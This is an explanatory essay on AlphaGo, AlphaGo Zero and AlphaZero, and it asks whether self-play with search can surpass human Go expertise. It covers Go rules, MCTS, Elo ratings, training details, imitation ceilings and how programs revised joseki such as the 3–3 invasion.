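# Whether systems that combine search and learning can surpass human expert knowledge, and what follows for judging AI by human standards

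## Go, its expert tradition and the programs that play it

People had been playing the board game Go for more than 2,500 years when the AI company DeepMind presented the program AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random play, and learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Within days it beat the earlier AlphaGo program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

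The result raises two questions: whether a system that never saw a human example can exceed the knowledge human experts have accumulated, and, if it can, what expert judgement is still worth as a standard for machines. Go provides unusually clear evidence on the first question, but the second is harder to settle because outside games people often have little besides expert opinion to judge a machine's work by.

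Lee has offered an answer to both. In a post on Google Korea's blog ten years after the match, which Segye Ilbo's *이세돌 "알파고, AI 시대 미리 보여준 사건"* reports, he wrote that no human can match AI's power in fields with clear rules, such as Go. In his view, setting the overall standard, choosing the direction and making the final judgement by one's own values remain for humans alone. This is an opinion, published by the company that owns AlphaGo, but it shows that the disagreements are about how much of the machine's success depends on clear rules and whether people who cannot match a machine can still set the standard for it.

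### The rules

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, which survives as long as it has at least one empty point next to it. When the opponent fills the last of those points, the opponent captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, or "alive", because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

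In Go, each player tries to control more of the board than the opponent. The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules, which were used in the match between AlphaGo and Lee, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection in their territory, the area their stones surround. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points as compensation, which came to 7.5 in that match. The half point prevents a tie. A win counts the same whatever the margin.

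A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, to make the game close. Two handicap stones amount to a lead of roughly 18 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, which covers a July 2026 series between the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, and the Go program KataGo.

Go has no hidden information and no randomness. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, describes it as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. The score does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Every position therefore has a definite winner under perfect play, meaning that both sides choose optimally at every move, so an expert's belief about who has the better position can be false.

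Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, because there are too many possible games to check. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 250 and the length of a game at about 150 moves, against 35 and 80 for chess. Those figures imply roughly 250^150 possible sequences of moves, a number with about 360 digits.

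### What experts know and how they pass it on

Players who cannot compute the best move need shortcuts, and Go experts have built up a very large stock of them. The best known are the joseki, corner sequences that experts regard as fair to both players. Games usually start in the corners because territory there takes the fewest stones to enclose, since two edges of the board already form part of the boundary. In a typical joseki, one player takes the corner and the other gets a solid wall of stones facing the centre, which will help in later fights. Some joseki are short, but others have a great many branches, and players have documented many hundreds of variations of the most intricate one, the taisha.

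A joseki saves a player from working out moves that others have already worked out. In the second game of the 2026 series, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, one long joseki took the game to 53 moves in about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board. That is under six seconds a move, even though one deviation in this type of sequence can badly damage a player's position, as Korea JoongAng Daily notes. Nobody works out such a sequence at the board that quickly, so Shin must have known it beforehand.

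Opening theory covers the whole board, including which corner points to take and how the result in one corner affects the next. Here the moves are rarely forced, so players have studied whole-board patterns much less systematically than joseki. Players pass on other knowledge in proverbs that a beginner can remember. "Corner, side, centre" gives the order in which to look for territory. According to another, learning joseki makes a player two stones weaker, meaning that someone who memorises sequences without understanding them gets worse. Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century, compared choosing a joseki to choosing a medicine, where the wrong choice can kill. A sequence that is fair to both players within its corner may be a disaster given the stones elsewhere, and no joseki dictionary can list every board on which it fails. Pupils learn to judge which sequence suits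 the board by replaying professional games, solving problems about which groups live and die, and going over their own games with a teacher.

Conventional wisdom here means what a field's experts broadly agree is good practice. In Go it consists of the accepted joseki, the principles of the opening and the proverbs. No authority issues it; a sequence becomes a joseki when professionals accept it in their own games, and it can drop out when someone finds a flaw, sometimes one too slight for amateurs to exploit. The consensus has real evidence behind it, because strong players have had every incentive to punish bad sequences and have tried to do so.

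The evidence still has a gap, because professionals mostly play moves they already believe in. They rarely give a serious trial to a move that everyone considers bad, so a mistaken judgment can persist because nobody has played the games that would correct it.

From 1933, a group of Japanese players around Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen questioned the preference for corners and sides. They played for early influence in the centre, sometimes putting the first stone on the central point. The radical phase lasted three or four years, and later players kept some of its ideas and dropped others. Players could therefore revise the tradition, but those who did had all learned the game from other people.

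### Search and learning

The programs use search and learning to play a game too large to compute in full. Search means looking ahead through possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. Learning means using data to adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with many tunable numbers, so that its predictions or choices improve.

In AlphaGo learning makes search affordable. The policy is the probability that a network gives each legal move in a position. A search that concentrates on the probable moves has far fewer branches to follow. The value is a network's estimate of who will win from a position, and it lets the search stop well before the end of the game and use the estimate in place of the result. Silver and colleagues define the value of a position s under a policy p as the average outcome when both sides choose their moves by p from there on, with +1 for a win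 and −1 for a loss:

v(s) = E[z | s, both sides play by p]

A value defined this way describes the outcome of a game between two players like the network, which may differ from the outcome under perfect play. The designers hope the two come close as the policy improves, but no step in the calculation guarantees this at any particular position.

AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks more often at moves that are probable, little explored or turning out well. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech history of the match, credits Rémi Coulom with bringing MCTS to Go in 2006. His program played out many fast random games from a position and noted which moves won most often. This helped because it is hard for a program to judge who is ahead in Go. A chess program can get a rough idea by counting pieces, but in Go every stone has the same worth and the result depends on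 which groups live. With MCTS, programs reached the level of experienced amateurs, but they beat leading professionals only when given four handicap stones. In 2014 Coulom guessed that a win without a handicap might be ten years off, but it came about a year and a half later.

Imitation learning trains a system to predict and copy what human experts did, so the system improves by matching the expert's move, even where the expert blundered. Self-play instead trains a system on games that it plays against itself, and it improves by learning to win them.

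In a search-plus-learning system, search improves on the network's choices, and the network then trains on what the search found. AlphaGo Zero works this way. The 2015 version of AlphaGo also used search and learning, but its networks did not train on the search results. It searched while playing matches, and its networks trained on human moves and on games that the policy network played without search.

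### The Elo scale

Comparing programs requires a measure of strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating. It is a scale of relative playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If player A has rating A and player B has rating B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

AlphaGo Zero has a rating of 5,185, which is 327 points above the 4,858 of AlphaGo Master, the strongest version before it. Dividing 327 by 400 gives 0.8175, and 10 to the power of −0.8175 is about 0.152, so the expected score E is 1/1.152, or about 0.87. The formula thus predicts that Zero wins about 87 games in a hundred. It won 89, which is close, but this isn't a severe test because ratings are calculated from game results. Silver and colleagues equate a gap of 230 points, or an expected score of 79%, with roughly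 one amateur rank on KGS, an online Go server.

Ratings have several limits as descriptions of machines. Only the differences between them are meaningful. Adding a thousand points to every player's rating would change no prediction, so a rating cannot show how far a player is from perfect play. Large gaps are also hard to measure directly. A lead of 1,000 points predicts a score of 99.7% and a lead of 1,400 predicts 99.97%, so winning all of a hundred games is consistent with either. Finally, a single rating cannot represent an opponent who is weak in general but has found one trick that works.

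### The versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind named two of the four main versions after the professionals they played.

| Version | Date | Opponents | Elo rating | Learned from human games? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion (won 5–0) | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Lee Sedol (won 4–1) | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 to May 2017 | Professionals online (won 60–0); Ke Jie, world number one (won 3–0) | 4,858 | Yes |
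| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master | 5,185 | No |

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, and other programs have taken its place. KataGo, an open-source program by the computer scientist David Wu, builds on the same self-play methods. Programs of this strength have since become easy to obtain. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes a demonstration in March 2026 in which AI agents took about twenty minutes to build a Go application around an open-source engine. Lee played it briefly and thought it was stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. Few people are better placed to make that comparison, but it is one player's impression from a short trial.

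The program that beat Lee Sedol learned from human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, state that the earlier versions of AlphaGo all trained at first on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals. Lee's defeat therefore shows that a machine can start from human knowledge and surpass it, but only AlphaGo Zero is evidence that a machine can do without that knowledge.

The 2016 paper, which describes the version that beat Fan Hui, shows most clearly how much the earlier programs owed to people. Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS and trained a policy network to predict the human's next move. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. They then trained a copy of this network further by having it play against earlier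 versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network. The two networks had the same structure and used no search in these games, so the gain came from training to win rather than to predict human moves.

Self-play also supplied training data that records of human games could not. A value network trained on whole human games memorised their outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on its training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share one result, so millions of positions contain far fewer independent examples. The team then generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and training on these made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

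The program that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 took its candidate moves from a network trained to imitate human players. A second network, trained to win, beat this one head to head, but Silver and colleagues found that the search gave better results with the human-trained network. They presume this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while a network trained to win settles on a single best one. They used the stronger network to train the value estimates.

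## How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights in its neural network and trains the network on the results of its own searches. It has no network trained on human games to guide those searches.

AlphaGo Zero's training works because looking ahead helps even a poor player. A beginner who checks what might follow each candidate move plays better than the same beginner moving on instinct. If the beginner then learned to play those better moves by instinct, looking ahead would find even better ones. The training repeats this cycle without human examples at any step.

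### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both policy and value, while earlier versions used separate networks. Its input is the current position, the seven positions before it and the colour of the player to move. The policy output gives a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The value output estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

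Training runs as follows:

1. The programmers set the network's parameters to random numbers, so its probabilities and values mean nothing yet.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs an MCTS of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network, and counts how many of them tried each legal move. It chooses its move according to these counts.
3. The game continues until both sides pass, one side resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. The rules determine the winner.
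4. The program stores every position from the game, together with the share of simulations that each move received there and the eventual winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to those shares and its value comes closer to the actual results.
6. The program returns to step 2 with the new network.

At first the search is nearly worthless because it depends on a random network. But the game results are sound from the start, since even a game of random moves has a winner under the rules. Positions near the end of such a game are the easiest to judge because little can still change. Once the network's values for those positions are roughly right, a search from slightly earlier positions can tell good moves from bad ones. Sound estimates can then spread back towards the opening.

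These steps run at the same time. Each round of self-play produces 25,000 games, and training draws random batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the program tests the new network in 400 games against the best one so far and adopts it for self-play only if it wins more than 55% of them. Over 400 games between equal players, the standard error of the score is 2.5 percentage points, so an equally strong network would pass only about once in forty tests.

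A program that plays itself could end up repeating the same few games. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero chooses each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to the number of search simulations each move received. After that it plays the move with the most simulations. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network rates close to zero. The noise does little harm because the search can still reject a move that turns out badly.

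### How the search divides its simulations

Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the search adds the value to the record of every move on the path. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played quick games to the end from such positions, but AlphaGo Zero uses only the network's value.

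At each position s on the way down, the search takes the move a with the highest score Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average of the values that simulations returned after move a, and it starts at zero. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network's policy gives the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and the sum under the root sign counts the simulations for all moves b from that position. The constant c_puct sets how much the search explores.

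The term U is a bonus that grows with the prior and shrinks each time the search tries the move. Suppose none of the first 100 simulations has tried a move whose prior is 0.2. With c_puct at 1, the bonus for that move is 0.2 × 10 / 1 = 2, which equals the difference in value between a certain loss and a certain win, so the search will soon try it. After a thousand simulations of a move, its bonus is usually a few hundredths at most, and its average value determines how many more simulations it gets.

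When the simulations are finished, the search turns the counts into a probability for each move:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ)

The number τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the simulations, and as τ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the move with the highest count. Counts are more reliable than average values because a move the search tried only twice can have a high average by luck, while a move gets a high count only if it keeps doing well.

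### What the network learns from a search

Training changes the network's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. For a single position it is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and v is the network's value. If v is 0.5, the term is 0.25 when that player went on to win and 2.25 when the player lost. Similar positions can lead to wins in some games and losses in others, and the term is then smallest on average when v equals the average result. If the program wins 80% of the games from a certain kind of position, training pushes the value towards 0.6.

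The second term compares the search's probabilities, π, with the network's, p. The expression πᵀ log p multiplies each move's probability under π by the logarithm of its probability under p and adds up the products. With the minus sign in front, the term is smallest when p equals π. In the last term, θ stands for the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant, 0.0001, unrelated to c_puct. This term keeps the parameters small, which discourages the network from memorising its training positions.

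Silver and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a form of policy iteration, an older method that alternates between estimating how well a policy does and using the estimates to improve it. In AlphaGo Zero, search improves the policy and the finished games supply the estimates. Because the program searches before every move of those games, the estimates reflect how well the network plays with search, which is much better than it plays alone.

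### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a position has only two possible moves. The network gives the conventional move A a probability of 80% and the unusual move B a probability of 20%. Looking ahead gives A an average value of 0.50 (a 75% chance of winning) and B an average value of 0.60 (an 80% chance). For simplicity, these averages stay fixed throughout the search. The exploration constant c_puct is 1.

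At first the prior dominates, and most simulations go to A. Each one reduces A's bonus, until B has the higher score and the search turns to B. From then on the search keeps the two scores nearly level, since it always adds to the count of whichever move is ahead and so lowers that move's bonus. After 100 simulations, about 55 have gone to A and 45 to B:

A: 0.50 + 0.8 × 10 / 56 = 0.643

B: 0.60 + 0.2 × 10 / 46 = 0.643

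B now has more than twice the share that the network gave it, but A is still ahead, and a program that stopped here and played the move with the highest count would play A. B overtakes A at about 140 simulations. After 1,600, the split is about 300 to 1,300:

A: 0.50 + 0.8 × 40 / 301 = 0.606

B: 0.60 + 0.2 × 40 / 1,301 = 0.606

The training target for this position is therefore about 19% for A and 81% for B. The old network's probabilities were 80% for A and 20% for B, which give a policy term of 1.35 in the loss. The lowest possible value is 0.48, so training moves the network towards B.

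The change also helps the next search. If the new network matches the target and the average values stay the same, about 91 of 100 simulations go to B, which is a clearer preference than the program previously got from 1,600. With the full 1,600, it can search further into the positions after B, where the same process can find other moves that the network underrates.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains in general how the search divides its simulations among moves. The number each move receives approximates the solution to a trade-off between favoring moves with a high average value and staying close to the network's prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that the exact solution essentially makes the scores of all the moves equal, which is the condition that determines the two splits above. Under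 the bonus formula, the prior's influence is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, so running sixteen times as many cuts it to a quarter.

With too few simulations, the search can make the network worse. In the example, if the first simulation goes to A, so do the next twelve, because B's average value stays at its initial zero until the search tries B. A search of ten simulations would then produce a training target of 100% for A, and training would push the network further from B, the better move.

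*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, is not guaranteed to improve its policy when it runs only a few simulations. The paper describes a later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, that addresses this problem. The variant uses the network's probabilities to draw a random set of candidate moves without repeats, divides its simulations among them, and drops the weaker candidates in stages until one is left. Its training targets come from the moves' estimated values rather than from how often the search tried them, so an untried move can still get credit. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this kind of search has been proven to improve on the network's own policy, whereas people often use other kinds of MCTS mainly as heuristics. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero's search improved its policy is empirical. It ran 1,600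 simulations per move in a game with about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and successive networks kept winning their test matches.

### When the value estimates are wrong too

The example assumed that the network underrated B but that its values for the positions after B were right. The network learns its move probabilities and position values from the same games, so both could be wrong in the same direction. If B is really the better move but the look-ahead values are reversed, at 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, then B gets only about 65 of 1,600 simulations, or 4%. Training would lower B's probability from 20% to 4%, so the search would have strengthened a mistake. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves the policy only as long as the value estimates are accurate enough, which they are not in this case.

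The correction has to come from finished games. The policy is trained to match the search, but the value is trained to predict the actual winner, which no estimate of the position affects. In the opening, the program draws its moves in proportion to their visit counts, so it still plays B in about 4 of every 100 games that reach this position. If it wins 80% of those games, their average result is 0.6, and training raises the value of the positions after B towards that figure. As the games played with A bring A's value back down to 0.50, the search sends most of its simulations to B and the network's policy follows, as in the original example. Until then, the noise in the priors helps keep B from disappearing altogether.

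This can take a long time. A game supplies search counts at every move but only one result, and *Targeted Search Control* notes that this shortage of independent results can slow value learning. After the thirtieth move, the program plays only the move with the highest count, so it may never play B in a middle-game position. Any correction there has to come from similar positions in other games.

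The results also depend on how well the program plays after B. If B is good only with the right follow-up, and the program doesn't yet know it, the program will lose those games too. The low value is then accurate for this program, even though it would be wrong under perfect play. Finished games therefore correct mistakes about moves that the program sometimes plays and can follow up competently, but they don't guarantee that it will find every good move.

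Professional Go players can also learn from finished games, but they seldom try moves that everyone considers bad. AlphaGo Zero loses nothing by trying such moves, and it is designed to play them in some of its games.

### Why imitation can set a ceiling

Silver and colleagues argue for doing without expert data because it is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and even reliable data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. Training a system to imitate an expert does not reward it for finding a better move than the expert's. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that assuming the copied experts are optimal limits how good the resulting policy can be.

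Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a precise version of the claim. Suppose that k experts supply the training data and that expert i chooses move y in position x with probability f_i(y|x). A model that imitates them perfectly plays each move with the average of their probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ_i f_i(y|x)

If R is the average reward that a player earns, the model's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them:

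R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

A perfect imitator is therefore never better than the best expert in its data. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the move in any position, and that the model plays each move, including mistakes, with the probability it has learned.

If the model instead plays at a low temperature, nearly always picking its most probable move, it can do better than everyone it learned from. Suppose each of many weak players finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of ten different mistakes, each 6% of the time. A perfect imitator would also find the right move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays its most probable move would in effect take a vote among the players and find it every time, because no single mistake is as common as the right move.

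Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next character in game records from the online server Lichess. Each model's training data contained only games by players below a certain rating, and no model was given the board or the rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models whose data stopped at ratings of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points in the average position, but by much more in a few. This is what we would expect if the vote mostly removes occasional blunders.

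The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training data. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1,500 and 2,000 players. If so, the better players in the data shared more of their weaknesses, which a vote among them could not remove. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result, which gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what a human expert could devise.

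*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) widens the exception by describing three ways a model can outperform every individual expert it learned from. In its experiments, a small language model was trained on what simulated experts wrote about invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. A model can also beat every expert when specialists write mostly about what they know, or when it combines facts from different experts to answer a question none of them could answer alone. In all three cases, though, at least one expert already knew each fact the model needed.

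Abreu and colleagues add that people without expertise often share the same misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. In Go, experts share mistaken beliefs too. If the 60% of players who go wrong in the illustrative case all make the same mistake, a model playing at low temperature makes it every time. A joseki that professionals accept but that loses points is such a mistake, and a vote among professionals would only confirm it. To correct the mistake, a system needs evidence other than their choice of moves, such as the results of games in which a player departs from the joseki.

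Learning from human games limits how strong a program can become if imitation is the goal of training, but not if the program only starts from those games, as AlphaGo Lee did.

### Results and what they isolate

The first full training run lasted about three days. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move, and the network trained on 700,000 batches of positions. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, under the same two-hour time limits and match conditions as in Lee Sedol's match. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 of them across many machines, so greater computing power during the match cannot explain the result.

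A second run started from random parameters, with a network about twice as deep, and lasted 40 days. It produced 29 million games and 3.1 million training batches. The resulting version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11 and has a rating of 5,185. The ratings of all four versions come from a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. The team also included AlphaGo's results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo come out unrealistically high.

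AlphaGo Zero had a better network than AlphaGo Lee, so its 100–0 win doesn't by itself show that human games had been holding AlphaGo Lee back. In a separate experiment, the team trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, whose layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it, added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. Together these gains are nearly as large as the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee, although gains measured in one experiment may not add up the same way elsewhere.

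AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It had the same network architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started with human games, and it still used some handcrafted inputs and quick games played to the end. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 327 Elo points higher. Because the two programs differ in more than one way, this gap doesn't measure the effect of human games alone. Silver and Hassabis say the new method is more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The results strongly support the claim that a program can reach this level without human games, but they are weaker evidence that starting from human games does lasting harm. A network of the same design trained only to imitate human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero but lost to it.

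The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, which played its most probable move. Its rating was 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the same network with search. Nobody could test that prediction directly, but search clearly contributed a great deal during play. The network alone was also rated 684 points below AlphaGo Lee, so the evidence of superhuman play applies to the network and search together.

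The network's rating without search, 3,055, is only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. Under the Elo formula, the network would be expected to win about 37% of games between them. To play at that level without looking ahead, the network must have absorbed a great deal of what the searches found during training. The rating doesn't measure how strong the network would have become if it had trained without search, because search produced every target for its policy.

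### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Chess programs had been stronger than any human for years before AlphaGo, but they relied heavily on human chess knowledge. The best of them, such as Stockfish, combined a very fast search with rules for judging positions that strong players and programmers had designed and tuned over decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether AlphaGo Zero's method could replace that knowledge. It presented AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

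AlphaZero uses the same training loop and loss function as AlphaGo Zero, with a few changes. Chess and shogi games can be drawn, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how the rules apply, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight for training. AlphaZero does not do this because the rules of chess and shogi lack that symmetry. AlphaZero also updates one network continually, without waiting for a new version to win a test match. The team trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters, with almost identical settings.

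In the first matches, AlphaZero played 100 games against each opponent and lost none to Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a fuller evaluation in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, with three hours per side for each game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

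AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second in chess, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, and still won with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so these figures can't be used to compare their total computation, but they show that a learned policy can make a search far more selective. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the self-play games.

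In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run had produced a stronger version, so the result doesn't show that AlphaZero was the strongest. It does show that the method didn't need the board symmetries that AlphaGo Zero had exploited. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) considers AlphaZero important because it was the first program to be both general and strong, whereas earlier game programs had reached a high level through methods specific to one game.

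AlphaZero also departed from what experts teach in these games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, quote Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles. He observed that the program sometimes moves its king to the centre of the board, which goes against shogi theory and looks dangerous to a human player, yet stays in control of the game.

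## What became of human Go knowledge

AlphaGo Zero was built without human Go knowledge, and in that sense Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was right to claim that the program discarded the human edifice. It doesn't follow that the knowledge was wrong. If a student proves a theorem without opening the textbook, the theorem printed in it is still true.

Even the first claim has small exceptions. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built in: the rules, a scoring method, and the shape of the board and its symmetries. They left out the ban, used in all earlier programs, on filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. AlphaGo Zero could therefore kill its own groups and had to learn from lost games not to.

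When AlphaGo Lee played a joseki, that was weak evidence that the joseki was good, because the program had learned from people who played it. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so if it arrives at a human joseki, that is independent evidence that the joseki is good.

### What self-play rediscovered

Silver and colleagues followed the three-day training run and recorded how the program's play changed.

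| Hours of training | Play in games against itself |
|---|---|
| 3 | Goes greedily after captures, much as human beginners do |
| 10 | Most frequent corner sequence is a weak one |
| 19 | Shows the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 47 | Most frequent corner sequence is the 3–3 invasion, which professionals also play |
| 70 | Balanced game with several battles, which White wins by half a point |

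Some time after the 47th hour, the program switched from the familiar 3–3 invasion to a variation that was new to human players. It was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee by then, so it had reached superhuman strength while the corner sequence it played most often was still one that professionals knew.

The paper also gives the time at which each of five professional joseki first appeared in the self-play games. These times show that self-play reaches human sequences, but they are little evidence of how good those sequences are, because in millions of games with partly random openings, a sequence can turn up once without the program rating it highly. The frequencies over the whole run are more informative. None of the five joseki rose above about 0.4%, but even the sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often never rose above about 3.5%, because small differences in move order split the games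 among a great many sequences.

The evidence on general concepts is stronger. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned to handle capturing races, the initiative, good shape, the endgame and most of the other subjects that fill Go textbooks. Surprisingly, it mastered ladders, a basic subject, only much later in training. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group with every move and the other escapes by a single point each time, so the chase zigzags across the board. The group dies if the chase reaches the edge and survives if it reaches a friendly stone. Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, because the same step repeats and they can follow the diagonal by eye to its end. Silver and colleagues don't explain why AlphaGo Zero took so much longer. A plausible reason is that a ladder can last for dozens of moves and its result depends on the last of them,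 so a search that stops halfway can't determine the result unless the network already judges ladders correctly.

The program therefore learned much of what people teach, but in a different order.

### The 3–3 invasion

The corner sequence that AlphaGo Zero favoured at 47 hours of training is an example of how programs changed expert opinion. It starts with a Black stone on the 4–4 point, the fourth line from both edges. White plays underneath it, on the 3–3 point. Black blocks on one side and White crawls along the other. White ends up with a small living group in the corner, and Black gets a wall facing the rest of the board.

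Players knew these moves well before AlphaGo, and conventional wisdom covered when to use them. Teachers warned pupils not to invade the corner while the board outside was still empty, because the ten or so points gained there were worth less than the wall Black got in exchange, which would help Black in every later fight. They advised invading later, once other stones had made the wall less useful.

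Strong programs often invade the corner in the opening. They also tend to leave out the end of the old sequence, in which White pushed along the second line and connected. Those moves made the corner a little bigger, but Black's replies repaired the weak points in Black's wall. If White skips those moves and takes a large point elsewhere, the corner group can usually still live, and the wall keeps weaknesses that White can attack later.

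That explanation comes from players. A program gives a win rate for each move but no reasons, so people have to work out for themselves why the early invasion is good. According to these players, the experts had correctly understood the exchange as corner territory for outside influence, but had overvalued the wall and overlooked a way to weaken it.

### Confirmed, revised and abandoned

Self-play did not refute human Go knowledge in general. AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, yet it chooses the same move as professionals about half the time, far more often than it could by luck. Silver and colleagues compared the network's most probable move with the move a professional had actually chosen. The two matched in 49.0% of positions for the network from the three-day run and in 51.3% for the larger, stronger network from the 40-day run. A network trained on human games matched in 54.3%.

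The figure is of limited use because many positions in Go have an obvious move. Two players can agree on half their moves and still disagree whenever the choice is hard.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied the opening, when players have more options. They compared the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021 with KataGo's choices, and about 40% matched. For most of those years no program was worth copying, so much of the agreement probably comes from players finding the moves themselves.

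The opening moves also changed little, and programs still begin in the corners, as the proverb recommends. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studies 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and focuses on the first two moves. Strong programs disrupted players' choice of these moves only modestly and briefly, which Beheim takes as a sign that humans and programs had converged. By contrast, the same data show a surge of new openings in the early twentieth century, the period of Kitani and Go Seigen.

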